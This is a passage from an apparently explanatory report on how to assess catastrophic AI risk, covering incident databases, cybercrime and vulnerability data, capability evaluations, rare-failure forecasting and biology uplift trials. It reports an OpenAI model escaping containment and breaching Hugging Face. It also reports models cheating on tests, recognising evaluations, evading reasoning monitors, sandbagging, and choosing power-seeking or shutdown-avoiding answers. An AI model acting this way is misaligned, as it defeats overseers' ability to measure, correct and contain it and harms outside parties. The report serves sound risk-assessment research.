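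The trend in recorded incidents is also hard to interpret. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The editors added 108 incidents in the three months to January 2026, according to Atherton, and 148 in the three months to July. But at least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of fake videos around an election there and worked backwards through the local press. He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Some entries also describe much older events, including a wrongful arrest in 2021, so the totals for past years keep changing.

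The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, listed about 19,565 entries in early December 2026, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Most of the difference probably comes from how the two collections work. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models automatically sort news reports into incidents, which caused harm; hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm; and unrelated events. The OECD does not independently verify the reports. If newspapers return to a story more than four days later, the monitor is likely to record the new coverage as a separate event.

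The definition of a hazard as something that "could plausibly lead to harm" is broad. In early December, the monitor listed as hazards both an AI-driven cyberattack on Greek ministries, which defenders stopped, and a warning by Elon Musk that AI could cause human extinction. The attack is evidence about what attackers do and how well defences work, but the warning is an opinion, and more interviews in a given month could raise the count without any change in the danger. The OECD also observes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, though they seem to get more attention.

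A third collection, MIT's AI Incident Tracker, takes its reports from the AI Incident Database. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model reads the reports and rates each incident for 13 types of harm, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Its ratings agree with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. The ratings make it easier to separate minor incidents, such as misread names, from deaths, but the tracker has all the gaps of the original reports. It also misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes around half of the reported incidents to systems that generate video, voice or images. Journalists can notice a fake video and show it to readers more easily than they can an attempt to get help with a pathogen in a private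 conversation.

Jackson and colleagues describe problems that better sorting won't fix. Developers tend to publicise successes and not failures. Reports often leave out which AI tools or capabilities were involved. It is also hard to tell how much of an incident was due to AI and how much to the people using it. An assessor needs these details to fill in the branches of a fault tree.

### Cybercrime

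Cybercrime is the best-documented case, and it shows how much an assessor can learn from good records. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. Chatbots spread over the same period, but the timing alone doesn't show that AI caused the rise.

The FBI's figures for 2025 are the first to separate out complaints that refer to AI. PPC Land, a news site about digital marketing, puts the losses in those complaints at $893 million, which is about 4% of all reported losses and equal to only about 8% of the increase in reported losses since 2022. The true share could be larger, because a victim often can't tell whether AI wrote a message. The added harm could also be smaller than $893 million, because criminals would have stolen some of the money without AI. CyberScoop points out that nobody knows how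 many victims never report the crime.

Most of the losses also have little to do with a catastrophic cyberattack. IC3, the FBI centre that collects the complaints, lists $8.6 billion in losses from investment fraud and $435 million from data breaches. The total is therefore weak evidence of how easily criminals could shut down a power grid, because it mostly reflects how well they deceive people.

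Estimates of how much AI added to losses depend on the baseline. If losses would have grown by 10% a year from 2022 anyway, they would have reached $13.7 billion by 2025, leaving about $7.2 billion for AI and any other new causes. Baseline growth of 25% a year would leave less than $1 billion. The baseline is also getting harder to observe. Jackson and colleagues expect that as AI becomes part of ordinary criminal work in ways that are not obvious, attacks carried out without it will be increasingly difficult to find. Researchers may then have to recreate the baseline in experiments with volunteers who have no AI help.

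Another approach is to count only attacks with evidence of AI use. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 289 since January 2023, including 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. It grades the evidence for AI use as confirmed in 146 cases, strong in 110 and suspected in 33. AI reportedly did some of the attack work itself in 79 of the 177 attacks in 2026, compared with 13 of the 80 in 2025. That increase is large enough to take seriously, but only 57 of the 289 cases were reported by two or more independent publishers, so it could partly reflect what a few security firms and AI companies chose to investigate and publish.

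### Recorded flaws and exploited flaws

Software flaws have a longer and more systematic record. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker listed 97,664, up from 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search code. But the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

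If the share of flaws that were exploited stayed at 1.4% while the total rose from 48,150 to 100,222, the number exploited roughly doubled, from about 670 to about 1,400.

Other counts show smaller increases. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports figures from Cisco's security researchers. Published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. On these numbers, the exploited share fell by about a third. Google counted 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Google*), so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds. The three estimates of the increase, roughly 100%, 67% and 37%, come from lists with different rules for what counts as exploited.

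The public scoreboard Zero Day Clock deliberately does not divide exploited flaws by published ones. More organisations can now register flaws, so the number of published flaws has grown partly for administrative reasons, which do not affect the number exploited. Even a large rise in published flaws need not mean many attacks. In October, Microsoft published 1,415 security advisories, and attackers had exploited only one of the flaws in them. Assessing risk requires knowing the number and severity of successful attacks, which public vulnerability lists don't record. Jackson and colleagues note that these lists typically don't record AI's role either, even when other sources have confirmed it.

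Cybersecurity has the best records, and from them an assessor can say with some confidence that AI has greatly increased the discovery of software flaws and that attackers are exploiting more of them than before. The records don't show how much of the rise in exploitation AI caused. Assessors have far less evidence about engineered pandemics or loss of control.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters. Suppose 100 companies ran the grid agent from the fault tree. They would expect one long blackout in about 17 years, but about 12 dangerous commands every year. Within a year or two, they could reasonably estimate how often the agent sends such commands. They could also find out whether intruders tend to disable the automatic check, a possibility the original tree overlooked.

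Having more near misses doesn't help by itself, however. If there have been 300 in four years and no catastrophe, the same calculation as before gives at most a 1% chance that any one of them becomes a catastrophe. But 300 near misses with a 1% chance each still allow three catastrophes in four years, which is the limit we started with. With 30,000 near misses, the limit for each one falls to 0.01%, but the total stays the same. To do better, the assessor has to know what stopped each event, because engineers can test a safeguard separately, whereas an event that was stopped by luck may go differently next time.

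Few of the near misses inside AI companies are on the public record. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that in September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken problematic steps. Many were not public, and most had caused no known harm in the real world. The number is less alarming given that the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, some of them designed to provoke misbehaviour. But outsiders can't calculate a rate of incidents per test, because they don't know how many incidents came from which tests. Mandatory incident reports and confidential reporting systems could supply some of the missing detail.

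In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached an outside company, the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls it the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models.

The incident does show that a model can act outside the limits its developers set and affect people who had no part in the test. Some scenarios for loss of control require that step, and nobody can now give it a probability near zero. The model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI used only internally, so an assessment that starts on the day of release would have missed it.

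We can't tell from this incident how often to expect such events. Even if it were the only one of its severity in four years, the true rate could be anywhere from about one every 160 years to 1.4 a year. It also doesn't show that a model could keep control if people were determined to stop it, or cause anything like the $1 trillion of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. OpenAI first understood the incident mainly as a security problem and only later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, so a database that classified it as a cybersecurity incident in July would have recorded the wrong cause.

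## Testing what a new model can do

A newly trained model has no incident record, but the company that trained it can run experiments. In a capability evaluation, testers give the model a task, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and record whether it succeeds. The results are usually the first direct evidence about a new capability, and they are easy to overinterpret.

### Successes and failures

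In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that an evaluation can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but one that fails might have succeeded with better instructions, further training or better tools.

In a cybersecurity test called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when given several. An assessor who had relied on the 5% figure would have underestimated its success rate by a factor of at least 14, although the model had not changed. This is a good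 reason to assess a model together with its tools and scaffolding, as Jackson and colleagues do.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failure is not, on its own, strong evidence that a skill is absent. How strong it is depends on how good the testers are at bringing skills out. Suppose an assessor gives a 30% chance that a model can do some dangerous task. If the testers would bring out the skill 80% of the time when it exists, a failure lowers the assessor's probability to

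$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7} \approx 8\%$$

If testers would find a skill only 10% of the time when a model has it, the probability that the model has the skill falls to 28% after they fail to find it. Nobody knows this rate for a real evaluation. Researchers could estimate it by planting a known skill in a model and asking a second team to find it, though a planted skill may be easier to find than one that arose in training.

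The testers' task also depends on the risk. To assess misuse, they only need to be better than attackers at getting dangerous help from the model. Testers can, for example, use a version without safety training, which attackers would have to steal. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle, but they think current evaluations very probably overlook important methods of attack or fail to bring out the model's full skill. Testers must meet a higher standard for loss of control, because a system acting against people's wishes might use skills that no human tester brought out.

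### When a score measures something else

Passing a test shows that a model can do the tested task, which may differ from the skill in the test's name. SWE-bench Verified, for example, uses automated checks to decide whether a model has fixed problems from real software projects. METR's *Notes*, a series of research updates from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in March 2026 that the projects' maintainers would reject about half of the passing fixes by recent AI agents. An agent that passes the checks on 70% of the problems might therefore produce acceptable work on only about 35%.

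A model can also pass a test by cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an evaluation of GPT-5 in which another AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning and caught many cases of cheating. Passing this way is evidence of how the model behaves, but it doesn't show that the model has the skill being tested.

METR (2026) found that most good benchmarks of how well models improve AI training algorithms report either no human score or only what people achieve in 8 or 40 hours. The benchmark problems are also often unlike the work at leading AI companies, where researchers have already heavily optimised the algorithms. A model could do well on textbook problems and still be unable to improve those algorithms.

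Even a good test stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it, which researchers call saturation. When GPT-4 Turbo exploited every flaw in its test, the score could no longer distinguish it from a model that could attack much harder targets. The score was still a correct lower bound on the model's ability, but too low to be useful. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that many benchmarks have become obsolete. In November 2026, METR reported that the skills models need for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

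### Recognising the test

Testers also use alignment evaluations to learn what a model tends to do. Some are honeypots, which give the model an apparent chance to cause harm unnoticed. In November 2026, METR reported on an experiment in which AI agents explored 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations. METR found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap.

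This makes it less reassuring when a model shows great skill in capability tests and behaves well in alignment tests. The model may be both skilled and safe, or it may have recognised which tests called for good behaviour. We can't tell which from METR's result, because a model can recognise a test without acting differently. The result also concerns the difference between two kinds of test, not between tests and real use.

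OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's safety testing, reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Such evasion matters because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to tell whether it has recognised a test.

A model can also perform below its ability without indicating it. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model might recognise a test for a dangerous skill, such as hacking, and deliberately do badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks when the instructions call them routine security work, but only 25% when the instructions call them a safety test. A tester who saw only the lower score would miss more than a third of the performance the model showed on the supposedly routine work.

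Testers can guard against this inexpensively by running the same task under several descriptions and treating the highest score as a lower bound on the model's ability. This precaution would fail if the model recognised the test under every description.

Another check is to review a model's reasoning, which METR relied on partly when it concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. Testers can also train a model further on examples of a dangerous task, which may reveal its skill. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this requires examples, which don't exist for kinds of attack that nobody has discovered.

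### Failures too rare to see

A model that always tries its best can still pass a test because its failures are rare. Suppose it gives dangerous instructions in response to one query in a million. The chance of seeing this at least once in 10,000 test queries is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

Suppose a model fails on one in a million queries, and testers send it 10,000. They will miss the failure about 99% of the time. If people then send the model a billion queries, we should expect about 1,000 failures. The testers would need about three million queries to have a 95% chance of seeing even one.

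If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 5% standard applied earlier to four years without a catastrophe rules out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. A rate just below that would still cause almost 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluations typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

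Jones and colleagues' solution is to get more information from each query. Testers usually record only whether a single answer is harmful. Jones and colleagues measure the query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces a harmful answer on any one attempt. Two queries might both be refused when tested once, although one would produce a harmful answer once in a hundred attempts on average and the other once in a billion.

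Much of the risk comes from the few most dangerous queries, so the method looks only at those. It uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century. Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

The score rises with the probability. If the highest scores follow a common pattern known as a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above $\psi$ lies close to a straight line:

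$$\ln P(\text{score} > \psi) = a\psi + b$$

Here $a$ is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. For the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, the left side is $\ln(1/n)$, which gives

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

Jones and colleagues find $a$ and $b$ from the ten highest scores in the evaluation. They then put in a much larger $n$ and convert the resulting score, $\psi_n$, back into a probability, $p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$.

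In powers of ten, the formula means that every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent by the same factor, which is a half in this invented example.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the most dangerous one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-8}$ | Measured |
| 1,000 | $10^{-4}$ | Measured |
| 10,000 | $10^{-2}$, or 1% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | $10^{-1}$, or 10% | Forecast |

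Testers who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no harmful answer. From the forecast, they would learn that 100,000 queries will probably include one that gets a harmful answer about one time in ten.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out a particular piece of harmful information. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and then measured the true value. To save computation, they mostly calculated the probability that the model would give one specific harmful answer, instead of sampling many answers and checking each one.

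When the new method used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse over 90,000, its forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all settings, its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more worrying than overestimates because they could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

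In a smaller experiment that came closer to real use, the researchers sampled many full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a key piece of the harmful information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the most dangerous query would succeed more than half the time.

They also examined misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They wrote 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that set a model up for a particular job) and gave the model multiple-choice questions under each. Their predictions of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, and by 14 points for questions on which no prompt in the evaluation had made that choice more likely than not. The second figure matters more for safety because ordinary testing would have found nothing in those cases. However, a model's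 answer to a multiple-choice question may differ from what it does with real tools.

The experiments also showed that a harmful answer can be likely across many queries even when no single query is likely to produce one. If people send a million different queries once each, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%.

The method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model's answers and that users may find new uses for the model. They also forecast for at most about 1,000 times as many queries as they evaluated, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. They expect the method to extend that far, but nobody has checked. If one query in ten million uses a trick that defeats every safeguard, the ten highest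 scores out of 1,000 may contain no sign of it.

Testers must also name the behaviour in advance and be able to recognise it. They can therefore use the method to forecast how often a known failure will occur, but not what new skills the next model will have.

### Predicting skills before they arrive

Companies would like to know what a model will be able to do before they build it. The most regular measure of progress they have is pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, the loss over $T$ tokens is

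$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t$$

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, $e^L$.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that AI developers use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

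But the faster rate may not last. The forum commenter gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the fall in loss should slow again once OpenAI has caught up. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the code sample is small.

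Even a lasting acceleration would not show which skills are coming. In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer (not the Kaplan of Kaplan and Garrick), replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but this forecast leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the essay, lists the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on a capability index.

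| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.026 lower than o3's, which is more than a year's progress at the old rate, but it scores 12 points lower than o3.

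The two kinds of measure have also disagreed about when progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures by April and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Yet Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that when the loss began to fall quickly, two capability indices showed no matching change in trend. METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use additional output tokens, which loss doesn't measure.

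### Why loss does not name the next dangerous skill

A model's pretraining loss gives some indication of its skill. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that models of different sizes performed alike on a range of tasks if they had the same pretraining loss. Those models had the same training data and basic design, which isn't true of successive commercial models.

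The larger difficulty is that loss is an average over every token. Suppose that one token in a million depends on some dangerous skill, and that a new model raises the probability it gives to those tokens from 1% to 90%. This is an enormous improvement in the skill, but it lowers the loss by only

$$10^{-6} \times \ln\left(\frac{0.90}{0.01}\right) \approx 0.0000045$$

At its pre-2026 rate, OpenAI's loss fell by that much about every two hours. Slightly better predictions of common words could lower it by the same amount. Because OpenAI measures loss on its own code, a new skill in biology might not affect the loss.

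Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that models often make sudden advances during training that a smooth loss curve hides. They developed a way to separate the changes in loss that the curve averages together. This could help researchers notice a skill as it forms, but it requires a model that is already in training.

Someone could have predicted which skills would appear at which level of loss, then checked the predictions as new models arrived. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that nobody made such predictions. If forecasters published them now for OpenAI's next few models, we could find out whether loss is useful for predicting skills.

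Companies also look for precursor capabilities, easier skills that they expect a model to acquire before a dangerous one. A model might learn to find simple software flaws before it can attack a well-defended network, for example, and the company would add safeguards in between. Barnett and Thiergart explain that this can fail if the gap between the two skills is shorter than the time between tests, or if a single advance produces both at once. If a precursor normally appears a year before the dangerous skill, a company that tests every six months has time to respond. If progress in both skills became seven times as fast, the warning would shrink to less than two months, and the company could miss it.

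If the risk is misuse, a company that misses early warning signs can still test the finished model and decide not to release it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testing at that stage may be too late to prevent loss of control, because a dangerous system could already act against its developers during training or internal use.

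## Trials that measure how much AI help adds

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory work in their own specialties, according to METR. The score doesn't show whether o3 would let an untrained person do laboratory work they couldn't do without it. Researchers can measure how much help the model adds, called uplift, with a randomised trial.

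The organisers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about, usually novices, and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use AI models and the internet, while the control group has only the internet. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders who don't know who was in which group decide who succeeded. Because the groups differ in talent and motivation only by chance, a large enough gap in their results is probably due to the AI.

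A trial measures risk more directly than a benchmark does, because it compares what people achieve with a baseline. In the earlier formula for expected harm, $N \times P \times h$, a trial estimates how much AI changes $P$, the probability of success, for one part of an attack. It doesn't measure how many people would attempt an attack. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also warns that people in the control group may secretly use AI, and that a company may update its model partway through the trial.

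### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest trial of this kind in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. (LLM stands for large language model, the technology behind chatbots.) The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, they used only low-risk materials to attempt tasks that together model how a scientist would make a virus from its genetic sequence.

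Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of objectives, but no instructions. The control group could use search engines, YouTube and online textbooks, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. The organisers blocked its access to AI tools and messaging apps. The other group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasionally using AI, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

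The main outcome, which the researchers fixed in advance, was success at all three core tasks.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |

The P value for the main outcome was 0.759. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time. So the trial gives no sign that AI helped novices complete the whole workflow.

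There are weak signs that AI helped with individual tasks. On cell culture, the AI group's lead just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the lead was significant, at 80% against 63% (P = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues tested four individual tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI made no difference to any of them and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant is about 19% ($1 - 0.95^4$).

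Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they added after seeing the data. They estimate that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, but this is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be, because people who get ahead early in a task tend to stay ahead.

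### How large a trial has to be

Only nine people completed all three core tasks. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose a share $p_1$ of people succeed without AI and a share $p_2$ with it, and call the average of the two $\bar{p}$. The number of people needed in each group is about

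$$n = \frac{\left(z_\alpha\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here $z_\alpha = 1.96$ sets the usual 5% standard of significance, and $z_\beta = 0.84$ sets the power at 80%. To detect a rise from 6% to 12%, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 \times 0.405 + 0.84 \times 0.402)^2}{0.06^2} \approx 356$$

This is for a two-sided test, which can detect a difference in either direction. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI and requires fewer people.

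| Success with AI, if 6% succeed without it | People per group, two-sided | People per group, one-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1,209 | 953 |
| 12% | 356 | 281 |
| 18% | 114 | 90 |
| 22% | 73 | 58 |

A trial with about 76 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raises the success rate from 6% to roughly 22%, or to 19% with a one-sided test. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. An effect of that size matters because it would roughly double this part of the risk. The result does make a very large effect unlikely, since the 95% interval for the main outcome runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

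The trial was too small because novices did worse than almost anyone had predicted. After pilot tests, Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed forecasters and biologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median predictions were 12% and 27%.

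Treating the three core tasks as independent in a fault tree would have underestimated the baseline rate of completing all of them. Multiplying the control group's success rates on each task gives about 1%, but 6.6% of the group completed all three. People who succeeded at one task tended to succeed at the others, and nobody could attempt virus production without first growing cells successfully.

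Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, had earlier run a much smaller trial with ten of its employees, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that three of the five people with AI completed a three-day task on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference and four of the ten would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would put at least three of those four in the AI group about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the control group had expert help as well as the internet.

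Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical power, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation. They would rather record in detail how people use AI at each step. Such records can show how AI helps or hinders someone, which is useful for designing safeguards. But an assessor can't learn whether AI doubles the chance of success by watching ten people.

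### Stronger results at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a large effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in the same month as Hong and colleagues' study. Their 57 novices worked at a computer rather than in a laboratory, on eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Forty-seven participants with a science background worked either with AI or without it, and the other ten alternated between the two.

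In a study that the company Scale AI ran with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scale AI reports that the gaps were largest on longer and more complex tasks.

The multiplier makes the novices sound more competent than they were. *Novice Uplift?*, a newsletter article that criticises the study, puts accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. They did better than experts on three of the four problem sets that both groups attempted. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, so this comparison may overstate the novices' ability.

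More surprisingly, the AI models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. The novices ignored good answers or failed to get them from the model.

### Why the results differ

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. This is plausible, because an AI model can supply the answer to a written question but can't carry out laboratory work itself, and both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. But the trials also differed in their participants, length and scoring, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of physical work. A better test would give the same people a planning task and a laboratory task on the same subject.

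Many biologists would attribute the gap to tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain through practice and can't easily write down. If they are right, better models will help novices only a little, but if the gap arose instead because the models gave bad advice, better ones could help a great deal.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found evidence of bad advice. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, a US research organisation, they reread the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the cloning task, which includes a choice of materials that a person can make entirely at a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people as choosing correctly because the right items were among those they requested. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of them used the right materials and method in their final attempt. Twelve people succeeded, so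 the success rate at the practical stage was 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

The 41% may be too high an estimate for all novices, since people who notice bad advice may also be more careful in the lab. Bad advice could explain why the AI group did no better at this task, but not why the control group, which had no AI, did about equally poorly. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, which is a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to current models.

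Some direct evidence also counts against tacit knowledge as a barrier. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard to learn without a teacher, yet 55% of the control group managed it. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further, concluding that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. They base this on examples of what models can explain, but about 95% of the people given models in the Active Site trial failed to complete the core tasks, even though those models could explain a great deal.

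### Plans that nobody carries out

By mid-2026, researchers had published about 11 trials of AI help with biological tasks. Most took place at a computer, and several asked people to plan an attack on paper. One of these planning trials, an early RAND study of 15 teams, found no significant difference between plans made with and without 2023 models.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran a newer and far larger planning study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tested an unreleased model for Amazon with 527 non-experts. Some participants planned with AI from the start, some had only the internet, and some planned without AI on one day and used AI to revise their plan on another. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which ones AI had helped with.

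Gupta and colleagues decided in advance what would count as material uplift. AI had to improve some measure of plan quality by at least a tenth of its scale, and the improvement had to be statistically significant, for both new and revised plans. The model exceeded this threshold only for radiological weapons. After Amazon added safeguards, the researchers repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

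For biological weapons, the study found no material uplift, even though experts rated 19% of the AI-assisted plans as containing expert-level instruction. Judging the quality of a model's instructions is therefore a poor substitute for a comparison with a control group. AI could still have helped somewhat without the study detecting it, because each group had only about 45 people per weapon type and the standard was strict.

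The AI company Reflection ran a planning trial in which the control group also used an AI model. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares novices who used the company's new model, Beam, with novices who used Kimi K3, an existing model that anyone can download. This comparison measures Beam's marginal risk, so the trial could find no difference between the models even if both helped novices a great deal. The trial was too small to give a statistically significant result.

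### Novices or experts

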